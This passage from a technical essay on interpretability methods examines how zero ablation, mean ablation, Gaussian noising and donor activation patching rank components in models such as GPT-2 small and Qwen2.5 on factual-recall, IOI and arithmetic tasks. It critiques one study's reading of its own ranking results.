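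$$S_{\text{donor}} = \frac{C}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{C+N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C-N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

These are the additive model's scores for resample and zero ablation, $2\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, divided by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. A positive $\delta$ means that the varying part has the larger effect, which Guo and colleagues interpret as the layer transporting content. They interpret a negative $\delta$ as a sign that the layer mainly supports the computation, so removing it does damage regardless of the prompt's topic.

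The formulas also limit the ratio between the scores:

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor}}}{S_{\text{zero}}} = \frac{2C}{C+N} \le 2.$$

For a single pair of prompts, Khemais proved that neither effect bounds the other. Drawing donors and receivers from the same pool adds this one-sided limit on the average. It also means that donor patching counts the variance twice, as resample ablation does, while zero ablation counts it once, so any layer with a negligible constant part would have a ratio near 2. Most of the 2.31 is therefore what the scoring rule produces for such a layer, although Guo and colleagues take it as evidence that incorrect content is much more disruptive than absent content.

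The confidence interval is wide enough that 2.31 is compatible with the limit of 2. Attention layer 9 is harder to reconcile with that limit, since its ratio in the repeat run is about 4. The mean-ablation scores don't fit the additive model either. In that model, the mean score is $C/(2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y))$ and can't exceed the zero score, but it is higher than the zero score for both layers in the table above. Guo and colleagues say that $\delta$ shrinks when they use mean ablation instead of zero ablation because mean ablation is gentler, but a gentler method would have a lower score and make the difference larger.

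Guo and colleagues say that their classification of layers is evidence only under their model's assumptions, because no measurement on a real network can show how large the model's errors are. They checked the formulas on artificial data built to satisfy those assumptions, and the formulas predicted the correct sign in all nine settings. But $C$ was larger than $N$ in every setting, so they never tested a case where the constant part dominates. In GPT-2, a positive $\delta$ shows that donor activations move the output more than zero vectors do, but it is weaker evidence about the relative sizes of $C$ and $N$.

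### Does the layer carry the relation or the last word?

Guo and colleagues tested what kind of content the first MLP layer carries by choosing donors that shared either the subject or the relation with the receiver.

| Donor | First MLP layer |
|---|---|
| Shares neither | 0.214 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 |

Suppose the subject, the relation and everything else contribute separately to the score. The score for a donor with the same subject then excludes the subject's contribution, and the score for a donor with the same relation excludes the relation's. The three scores imply contributions of 0.133 for the relation, 0.042 for the subject and 0.039 for the rest, so the relation would account for about 62% of the total. These are point estimates, and the intervals around such scores are wide, but the relation matters more than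 the subject on any reasonable interpretation.

Attention layer 9 has the opposite pattern, scoring 0.014 with donors that share the subject and 0.067 with donors that share the relation. When Guo and colleagues patched individual heads in the last three attention layers, head 8 of layer 9 scored highest at 0.041, nearly the whole score of its layer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) independently supports this result by showing that the same head in GPT-2 small attends to a country's name and passes it to the final position when the model has to name the capital. The head was inactive in the paper's other tasks, so it may not serve factual recall in general.

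Guo and colleagues conclude that the first MLP layer transports the frame of the relation, meaning the kind of fact the prompt asks for. A simpler explanation is that the layer acts as part of the embedding. *Copy Suppression* treats its output as an "effective embedding", the vector that later layers read to identify the token at a position. In that paper, removing the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer changed GPT-2 small's average loss from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers didn't need the original embedding. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also describe the layer as a further or extended embedding.

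If this is right, replacing the layer's output at the final token mostly changes the information later layers receive about the prompt's last word. Prompts about different relations often end in different words, and do so more often than prompts about the same relation, so the effect of changing the relation would come largely from changing the last word. Using donor prompts with a different relation but the same last word as the receiver would distinguish between the two explanations.

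The tests with other donors fit the simpler explanation well. The last column gives the share of prompts on which patching the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference.

| Donor | First MLP layer | Attention layer 9 | Signs reversed, first MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 | 13.2% |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 | 14.0% |
| IOI sentence | 0.196 | 0.083 | 18.4% |
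| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 | 10.6% |

An activation from an IOI sentence disturbs the answer about as much as one from a factual prompt, although completing an IOI sentence doesn't require recalling a fact. Random noise has more than half the effect of a matched donor, and more effect than the zero vector. The scores therefore show that later layers depend on the right vector from the first MLP layer, but not that this layer moves the donor's relation into the receiver's run. $Y$ compares only the receiver's correct answer with a fixed wrong one, so its squared change doesn't distinguish a switch to an answer of the donor's type from a switch to something unrelated.

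Matching the donors also made almost no difference to the score. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with donors drawn from the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 prompts and with random donors. The first MLP layer's score stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 and didn't rise as the match became looser, while attention layer 9 never scored above 0.057. The first MLP layer's first place therefore doesn't depend on how closely the donors are matched, or on whether they are matched at all.

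To trace how the effect reaches the output, Guo and colleagues patched the first MLP layer while holding the outputs of the late layers at their values from the intact run. This removed 82% of the squared effect (95% confidence interval 77% to 86%). Late MLP layers alone accounted for 57 percentage points of that reduction and late attention layers alone for 17, while the remaining 8 were shared. The patched vector therefore acts mostly through the late layers, which explains why direct logit attribution ranks the first MLP layer only 11th. The result doesn't help determine what the vector encodes, since a wrong last word would also act through later layers.

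### IOI and Qwen2.5-1.5B

On IOI, the first MLP layer's $\delta$ becomes negative (−0.122), so zeroing the layer moves the output more than donor patching does. The largest positive values are +0.446 for attention layer 9 and +0.237 for attention layer 10, the two layers that contain the name movers. Guo and colleagues infer that a layer's role depends on the task.

The effective embedding explanation predicts this change of sign. Standard IOI sentences all end in the word "to", so the first MLP layer writes nearly the same vector at the final token of the original and donor sentences. Donor patching therefore changes little, while zero ablation still removes the word's identity. In the additive model's terms, the layer has a level but hardly any contrast. The layer could serve the same function in both tasks, since the difference in how much the last words vary would explain the change of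 sign.

Other studies removed this layer and found it important. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers one at a time on IOI, only the first had a large effect, and removing it reversed the sign of the average logit difference. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 small tracks singular and plural, and ablating the same layer reduced performance most. So deletion can show that this layer matters, and its ninth place is specific to one task and one way of summarizing the results.

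Guo and colleagues repeated the factual-recall test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 attention layers and 28 MLP layers. The first attention layer ranked first under donor patching with both random seeds, but its $\delta$ was strongly negative. The first MLP layer was in the top three and had a positive $\delta$. The ratio between its donor and zero scores was 5.37, far above the model's limit of 2. Guo and colleagues count the Qwen result as a replication because an early layer again ranks first. But by their own criterion, the leading layer is substrate in Qwen and content in GPT-2, so only the importance of the earliest layers replicates.

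### The pruning check

As a practical test, Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked layers and zeroed all the others at the final token. They measured how often the model still preferred the correct answer to the wrong one (50% by chance) and how much of the average logit difference remained.

| Layers kept | Donor ranking: accuracy, logit difference kept | Zero ranking: accuracy, logit difference kept | Random choice: accuracy, logit difference kept |
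|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0%, 78.5% | 57.4%, 26.4% | 59.5%, 26.7% |
| 4 | 75.4%, 50.2% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 63.1%, 35.6% |
| 8 | 81.6%, 76.4% | 81.4%, 63.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two layers, the donor ranking's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher than the zero ranking's (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 18.6). With four, the zero ranking had the higher accuracy, and with eight the two were practically equal. The donor ranking kept more of the logit difference than the zero ranking each time, but it kept less with four layers than with two. Since the four include the same two, restoring two more highly ranked layers reduced the logit difference in favour of the right answer. This suggests that the result depends heavily on how the remaining layers behave when so many contributions are missing.

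The zero ranking measures how much the intact model loses when one layer is zeroed. This test zeroes all but a few layers and measures how well those few perform, so it doesn't necessarily favour the zero ranking, even though both use zeroing. Attention layer 0 came first in the zero ranking because removing it damages the intact model, but it can still be of little use when only one other layer remains.

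The test also fails to separate the effect of the intervention from that of the summary score, because the donor ranking uses the squared score and the zero ranking uses the average drop. If Guo and colleagues had ranked zero ablation by the squared score, the first MLP layer would have come first there too, and both pairs would have included it. The 12.6-point lead is therefore not evidence that donor activations rank layers better than zero vectors do.

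Guo and colleagues also present the results as a form of compression. Keeping only the top eight layers would remove 54.3 million parameters, or 43.6% of the model, and they say that zeroing a layer's output is arithmetically the same as deleting the layer. That equivalence requires zeroing the output at every token, but they zeroed it only at the final one. All 24 layers still processed the rest of the prompt, including the subject whose name attention layer 9 reads, so a model with the other layers deleted could do much worse than 81.6%.

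## How much does the ranking depend on which donor is chosen?

Each way of choosing the donor input gives a different intervention, and two of these interventions can rank the same components differently. In the factual-recall experiment by Guo and colleagues, attention layer 9 scored almost five times as high with donors that shared the receiver's relation as with donors that shared its subject.

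Patching with a given donor reveals only the components that behave differently on the donor and the original input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process which person is named, but misses the ones that establish that the answer is a country, because those behave the same way on both prompts.

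### Three donors for one IOI sentence

Take the usual receiver, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and three donors of the same length:

- Names exchanged: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to"
- New names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave the apple to"
- Unrelated sentence: "The rain had stopped by noon, so the children went out into the"

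The table shows which donors change a component's activation, depending on what the component responds to.

| The component responds to | Names exchanged | New names | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first or the second name comes again | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which two people the sentence mentions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which name is the right answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether any name comes again | No | No | Yes |
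| The topic, the grammar or the last word | No | No | Yes |

A component needs a "yes" to score high, but a "yes" doesn't guarantee a high score because the change must also affect the logit difference. With the unrelated sentence as the donor, every kind of component in the table can score high, but the score doesn't show which difference between the prompts caused it. The other two donors miss some components but provide more information about the ones they detect.

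The choice of donor also affects the size of the scores. Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit of the correct name, "John". If the donor prompt swaps the two names, the head's contribution to the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" goes from +3 to −3, a change of 6. If the donor prompt uses new names, the head raises the logit of "Bob" instead, which isn't part of the difference, so its contribution goes from +3 to 0, the same change as under zero ablation.

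The choice of donor can reverse a whole ranking. In the earlier three-component example, the donor with exchanged names gave A, B and C scores of 0.2, 4.0 and 6.0. If none of the components affects "John" minus "Mary" in a sentence about Alice and Bob, using that sentence as the donor gives scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 0.5, the same as zero ablation. Depending on the donor, patching the same additive network can therefore reverse the zero-ablation ranking or match it exactly.

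Results from real networks are less clear. Li and Janson used donors with new names, and zero ablation still ranked components quite differently from donor patching. But they scored the whole prediction, so a boost for "Bob" counted as damage, and their scores included indirect effects.

### Different contrasts, different heads

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting sentences when studying GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The first changes the repeated name to the other name. The second replaces the first two names with random ones and keeps the giver's name. They used denoising, which patches activations from the original sentence into the corrupted one. They counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference, averaged over 500 sentences, was at least two standard deviations from the mean over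 all heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| What the corruption changes | Detected heads that help the right answer | Detected heads that work against it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first two names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Only one of the seven helpful heads, 9.9, appears in both rows. Changing the first two names picks out all three name movers, while changing the repeated name picks out only one of them, along with three S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

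Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that one corruption traces the identity of the names and the other traces which name is the right answer. The direction of patching probably contributes too. The second corruption removes "John" from the sentence, so restoring an S-inhibition head's clean output has little effect because the name movers have no "John" to copy.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* allows a comparison of two kinds of donor at the same patched position. Its prompts list three-token patterns that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB, and the model has to complete the last pattern. In one set of prompt pairs, the two prompts follow different rules. In the other, they follow the same rule, but the last pattern's two tokens are swapped. Each set gives a ranking of the heads at the final token. With ten examples in the prompt, the top five heads in the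 two rankings did not overlap in Gemma 2-2B or Llama 3.1-8B, and only one head appeared in both top fives in Qwen 3-4B. In Gemma, head 0 of layer 14 ranked first on the rule contrast with a score of 9.02. It was outside the top five on the token contrast, so its score there was at most 1.69, the score of the fifth-placed head.

Researchers can use this dependence deliberately. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes corrupting the facts in a prompt to find heads that read facts, and corrupting the rules to find heads that read rules. Benchmarks, however, need a fixed contrast. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the interpretability benchmark MIB assigns each input a fixed counterfactual input so that evaluations are consistent. This makes methods comparable, but their rankings still describe only the differences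 between the inputs in each assigned pair.

### Gaussian noise or a second prompt

Zhang and Nanda mainly compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Gaussian noising keeps the words but adds large random numbers to their embeddings. In both cases, Zhang and Nanda copied the same clean activations into the corrupted run, so any difference in the results had to come from that run.

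One experiment restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but that peak was hardly visible when tokens were replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. The two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. A researcher therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert results from one method to the other.

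The donor's effect on which heads stand out also varied by task. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, noise detected the same seven heads as token replacement, plus one more. On the Greater-Than task, ten heads in GPT-2 small were detected by at least one method, but only three by both. The heads found by token replacement largely matched those from earlier circuit studies, unlike most of those found by noise.

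Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution, and they looked for signs of this in the name movers. On clean IOI sentences, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads gave the two names similar weights, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs then recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after token replacement. The S-inhibition heads appear about half as important under noise, partly because the heads that read their output no longer respond normally.

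Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend token replacement because it produces ordinary prompts, and suggest noise only for tasks where no prompt of matching length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the model can still answer correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual, so the choice of noise level also affects the result.

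### Which way the activation moves

For any pair of prompts, the experimenter must also choose which one is the receiver. In Heimersheim and Nanda's small logical circuits, noising one of two redundant components (an OR circuit) has no effect, while denoising it has the full effect. The reverse holds when both components are needed (an AND circuit). If a full effect counts as 1, the interaction term is −1 for the OR circuit and +1 for the AND circuit. A minor component added to the OR circuit, with an effect of 0.2 in both directions, would rank above the two redundant components under noising and below them under denoising.

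Redundancy in trained models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a component with a full effect of 1 would score 0.3 under noising, still above the minor component.

Whether the AND problem arises can depend on the contrast between the prompts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, denoising the head fails because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the head does restore the answer if the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel". This fits their advice to start with narrow contrasts, which make denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

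*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* ranked the attention layer at layer 24 first under both noising and denoising, so the direction doesn't always change which component ranks first. High-scoring components generally had larger scores under noising than under denoising. The paper attributes this to redundant encoding, but the AND and OR circuits suggest that redundancy makes denoising scores larger, and that noising scores are larger when components need one another.

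A second experiment in the same paper used 160 pairs of goals, such as cooking a family dinner and becoming a top chef, which the model had to label "short" or "long". The researchers denoised each pair twice, once with each prompt as the clean one. This also covers noising, because denoising with the long-term goal as the clean prompt is the same run as noising with the short-term goal as the clean prompt. They patched the residual stream at the final token and measured how much each layer added to the recovery.

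| Clean prompt | Layers in order of contribution | Contribution of layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term goal | 22, 24, 27, 25, 21 | 0.221 |
| Long-term goal | 22, 21, 25, 24, 27 | 0.144 |

In this model, the same five layers rank highest in both directions. Layer 22 stays first, but the other four all change rank.

### Checking what the donor changed

A donor chosen to differ from the receiver in one respect often differs in others too. The long-term goals in the experiment above tend to involve careers and mastery, which feature in 46% of the pairs, while the short-term goals are more often domestic. A high-scoring layer could therefore be responding to achievement vocabulary rather than the length of time. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest patching between two short-term goals as a check, but leave it for future work. They also point out that the attention layer at layer 24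 ranked first on prompts about sums of money and dates, which don't contain this vocabulary.

Arithmetic makes it easier to change one thing at a time. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to read a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to output that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

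For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. A linear readout of the activations at the position of $D$ explained 96% of the variance in the quotient $N/B^D$. This suggests, but does not establish, that the position computes the quotient and passes it on.

To test this, Darade and Thorat paired each receiver with three donors, each of which changed just one of the three inputs. A donor's correct answer never matched the receiver's, so a transfer would be visible. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from the position of $D$ with what those positions would have read from it in the donor's run.

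| Donor differs only in | Receiver's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries the digit position rather than the quotient, which would also have changed with $N$ and $B$. Blocking the route entirely cut accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%, which shows how much the model depends on the route but not what the route carries. A single donor that changed all three inputs wouldn't have shown that either. All three donors used the same receivers, so differences between prompts can't explain the result. The result covers one route in small networks.

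#### Donors with different words

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches activations from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, and uses two controls. The shuffled-token donor follows the same rule as the receiver but shares none of its tokens, so only information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens can help. The random-head control patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule when patching the heads that the paper identifies as carrying the rule.

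| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled-token donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled donor works as well as the matched one, so these heads seem to carry only the rule and no information about the tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled donor gives 69% and 52% of the matched donor's improvement, which suggests that the same heads also carry token-specific information. A ranking based only on matched donors would combine the two. The random-head control tests whether patching any heads from a longer prompt would help. In Llama, patching random heads raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, so part of the 23.5-point gain there may not be specific to the circuit.

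#### Donors with the same answer or the same computation

A patched activation can change the output just by carrying the donor's answer, even if it carries no information about how the model reached that answer. The rule contrast in the pattern-completion task avoids this problem because the donor and receiver have the same correct answer. For example, if the donor ends in "x y" under ABA and the receiver ends in "y x" under ABB, both answers are x. Patching a head that carries only the answer then leaves the receiver's output unchanged, while patching a head that carries the rule makes the model apply ABA to "y x" and answer y.

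Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, makes such controls the centre of a study of attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main donor asks for a different computation from the receiver, such as adding clock times when the receiver subtracts them. Three control donors then test other explanations:

- A same-answer donor has the same answer string but needs a different computation. If it moves the scores as much, the effect may come from the answer itself.
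- A same-computation donor asks for the receiver's own computation in a different prompt. If it moves the scores as much, the effect isn't specific to the computation.
- The receiver's own activations should change nothing, which checks that the patching procedure works.

In Qwen2.5-7B, head 0 of layer 0 seemed likely to carry the operation in clock-time problems. It was the leading head in a set of five, and removing the set hurt performance on these problems far more than on others. Restoring the head's original output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Patching the head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a donor prompt with the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore transferred something broader than the operation. Someone ranking heads by the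 1.209 increase alone would have concluded that this head carries addition.

None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred a computation cleanly. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and most results were point estimates without confidence intervals. It is also unclear whether the method would detect a transferable operation. When Quirke checked this by injecting a vector known to carry a task, success rose from 26.7% to 80.0% if the prompt left the task open, but the vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke therefore treats the failures as limits on what these heads' importance shows, not as proof that no component carries the operation.

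### Averaging over donors

Using many donors makes a ranking less dependent on one unusual sentence, but the ranking still depends on which kinds of donor the set contains. If a set mixes donors with exchanged names and donors with new names, the scores for A, B and C in the three-component example are weighted averages of the two sets of scores above.

| Share of donors with new names | A | B | C | Order |
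|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.25 | C, B, A |
| 60% | 3.08 | 2.80 | 2.70 | A, B, C |

A small change in the mixture reverses the order, even though the network is additive and every individual score is exact.

The equivalence between averaging the effects of many donors and patching in their average activation generally breaks down when the rest of the network is non-linear. Write $f(a)$ for the output measure when the component has the value $a$ and everything before it stays at its value on the receiver. With a bar for the average over donors, the two operations give

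$$\text{average effect} = \overline{f(a)} - f(a_{\text{receiver}}), \qquad \text{effect of the average} = f(\bar a) - f(a_{\text{receiver}}).$$

For example, let $f(a) = a^2$, and let the component's value be −2 on one donor and 2 on another, so the average value is 0.

| Value on the receiver | Average effect of the two donors | Effect of the average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
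| 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Each method misses an effect that the other finds. The gap between them is approximately

$$\overline{f(a)} - f(\bar a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f''(\bar a)\,\mathrm{Var}(a),$$

which equals 4 here. It grows with the spread of the component's values across donors and with the curvature of the later computation. Both differ from one component to another, so the choice can change the ranking as well as the scores. The output measure is part of $f$, so a non-linear measure such as probability creates a gap even if the logits respond linearly.

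The average can also be a value that the component never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. If a head represented the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, patching in their average would insert the centre, which represents no day. Patching in each day separately and averaging the effects would keep every inserted vector on the circle.

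Li and Janson's counterfactual mean ablation, which inserts the average over the donor sentences, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A component's rank under this method typically differed by 26 places from its rank under donor patching. The difference could come from non-linearity or from the sentence templates, because each donor shared its receiver's template while the average mixed several.

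Patching in the donors' average activation takes far fewer patched runs than patching in each donor separately and averaging the effects. For one receiver, 100 donors and 156 components, it takes 156 patched runs instead of 15,600.

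## When does a changed ranking tell us something about the model?

Two rankings of the same components can differ for reasons unrelated to how the model works. There may be too few prompts to separate components with similar effects, the rankings may summarise those effects differently, or a replacement may damage the network in a way largely unrelated to the component's usual role. A researcher can test for each of these before interpreting a change in ranking.

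### Sampling noise among near-tied components

A ranking always puts some component first, even when no score stands out. For example, when Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, no combination of output measure and corruption produced a strong peak.

A paired bootstrap shows which positions in the rankings are stable. The researcher records each component's effect on every prompt under both interventions, then draws the same number of prompts with replacement and recomputes both rankings from that sample. After many draws, the share in which component $i$ ranks above component $j$ under zero ablation but below it under donor patching measures the support for that reversal. Guo and colleagues use 1,000 such draws to estimate the probability that one layer outscores another.

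The effects on each prompt have to stay together because they are often correlated. Suppose two components have average effects of 1.0 and 0.9 over 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each average has a standard error of 0.05, so the two confidence intervals overlap. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.05\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

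With $\rho = 0$, the standard error of the difference is 0.071, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be noise. With $\rho = 0.9$, it is 0.022, so the order is almost certain. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two components are tied.

In the factual-recall data, second and third place varied among attention layer 9, attention layer 10 and MLP layer 8 across the repeated runs. When Guo and colleagues reweighted the prompt pairs to balance the relations, MLP layer 10 came third, and neither attention layer 10 nor MLP layer 8 was in the top five. In this data, a component's move from third place to sixth between two interventions would therefore be weak evidence about the model.

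Resampling prompts doesn't show how much a ranking depends on the choice of donors. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patches the residual stream at several layers under three different pairings of donors with receivers. Of the twelve effects tested, the same ones were significant under all three pairings. But the effect at layer 45 was level with the effect at layer 42 under two pairings and well below it under the third, so the paper names no peak layer.

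Noise is a particular problem when the output measure is accuracy on a small benchmark. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 attention heads that became active when a model was trained to reason. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the score on AIME'24 from 30.0% to 26.6%. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so this is a drop of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems. Differences of this size are too uncertain to rank groups of heads without repeated runs.

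### A change of summary statistic or output measure

The eight-place gap for the first MLP layer in factual recall came mostly from comparing a squared score with an average drop. Researchers can catch this kind of mismatch by computing the same summaries for both interventions. In an invented example, zeroing component P lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. Zeroing Q lowers it by 3 on half the prompts and raises it by 3 on the other half. Donor patching doubles each of these effects.

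| Intervention and component | Average drop | Average absolute change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation, Q | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Donor patching, P | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Donor patching, Q | 0 | 6 | 36 |

P and Q would swap ranks if we used average drop for zero ablation and squared change for donor patching. But within each column, both interventions rank P and Q in the same order, so the reversal comes entirely from using different summary measures.

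The choice of output measure can also change the ranking. At one position in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patching changed the margin between answers by 0.550 (interval 0.271 to 0.831), which is clearly above zero, but the rate at which it flipped the answer was not. A component like this would rank as important only if the margin were used. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a measure with a threshold can also attribute the whole effect to whichever of many contributors happens to push the output across it. They suggest computing several measures and comparing the results.

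### Off-distribution damage

Adding mean ablation narrows down why a component ranks high under zero ablation. If the component ranks low under both mean ablation and donor patching, its high rank under zero ablation comes from the distance between its average output and zero. Mean ablation can't show whether the model needs that average or whether the zero vector itself causes damage, because keeping the average in place avoids both problems.

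Intermediate replacement values provide more information. Let $v$ be the final replacement and move the component a fraction $t$ of the way towards it:

$$v_t = (1-t)\,a(\text{receiver}) + t\,v.$$

In an additive network, moving a component's output a fraction $t$ of the way to its replacement produces $t$ times the full effect. If complete zeroing lowers the logit difference by 5.0, halving the output should lower it by 2.5. A drop of only 0.3 at the halfway point would mean that nearly all of the effect occurs between half output and zero, where the output may be outside its normal range.

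A larger change does not always have a larger effect. Park and colleagues intervened on a set of heads in Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on AMC, another mathematics competition, from 67.4% to 61.4%, but halving their output instead lowered it to 56.6%. On AIME'24, zeroing raised accuracy from 30.0% to 36.6% and halving lowered it to 20.0%, but these differences amount to only two and three problems.

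A ranking can also change when the response is smooth. As Ahmad and colleagues gradually ablated both core neurons in Gemma-2-9b-it together, later units that had opposed the model's verdict came to support it, while control units stayed flat. The ranking of these later units depends on how strongly the core neurons are ablated, but there was no sudden break to suggest that the network had stopped working normally. The change in ranking reflects an interaction between the later units and the core.

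Another option is to add random noise of increasing size. *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, an undated page from a project on the validity of interpretability methods, recommends noise at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations of the component's activations. It treats a smooth, steadily growing loss as a sign of a robust causal effect, and thresholds or reversals as signs of a fragile or confounded one. But its score, the clean logit difference minus the noised one, is signed, so positive and negative changes can cancel. In an additive network, mean-zero noise $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $b\varepsilon$, which averages to zero at every noise level, so the average score would miss a component with a large linear effect. The average squared change equals $b^2$ times the noise variance, so it would detect that component.

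Guo and colleagues use a simpler rule and discard any layer whose score exceeds 1. Their artificial data show that a score can exceed 1 without off-distribution damage. In two of six settings that satisfied their model's assumptions almost exactly, the donor scores were 1.035 and 1.012. A component that determines the whole output should score about 1, so the rule can exclude the most informative components. Conversely, replacing the first MLP layer's output with Gaussian noise gave a score far below 1 in factual recall, so the rule would keep that layer.

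The rule also excluded the first MLP layer in a task where GPT-2 small continues a repeated sequence. Patching this layer on one prompt moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th, and words from the donor prompt dominated the top five. Guo and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the output. But the donor words in the top five suggest that the patch also transferred information from the donor prompt, so the score alone doesn't distinguish that transfer from damage.

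### A four-way table of scores

If a difference in rank passes these tests, the component's positions in the two rankings suggest several explanations. "High" and "low" refer to its place within each ranking, because the two scores are on different scales.

| Zero ablation | Donor patching | Candidate explanations | Experiments that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Small contribution on this receiver; compensation by other components; disturbance from any unfamiliar vector; transfer of donor content | Zero the component on the donor prompt; hold later components fixed or remove several together; use noise and unrelated donors; check whether the answer moves towards the donor's |
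| High | Low | Needed constant; information shared by donor and receiver; damage from the zero vector; a constant that another component cancels | Mean ablation; more varied donors; intermediate values; zero pairs of components |
| High | High | The contrasted information; a vector that later layers need in nearly exact form | Donors that keep the answer or the last word; check the direction of the change |
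| Low | Low | No role in the task; a dormant backup; a role that this contrast misses | Ablate the suspected primary components first; change the donor |

Zeroing the component on the donor prompt as well gives a direct test of the additive explanation. From the formulas for level and contrast,

$$\Delta_i^{\text{donor}} = \Delta_i^{\text{zero}}(\text{receiver}) - \Delta_i^{\text{zero}}(\text{donor}),$$

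where the output measure is the same on both prompts, for example "John" minus "Mary". In the three-component example, zeroing C changes this measure by −0.5 on the receiver and by +5.5 on the donor prompt. The difference is −6.0, exactly the effect of patching C. If the equation holds for two components that exchange places, their levels and contrasts explain the reversal. If it fails by more than sampling error, the rest of the network has responded differently to the interventions. The two responses can still cancel by chance, so a match on one pair of prompts is weaker evidence than a match on many.

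#### Low under zero ablation, high under donor patching

Guo and colleagues take a donor score above the zero score as a sign that a component transports content, but the scoring rule produces part of that gap. In their artificial data with no constant part, the donor score was 1.035 and the zero score was 0.501.

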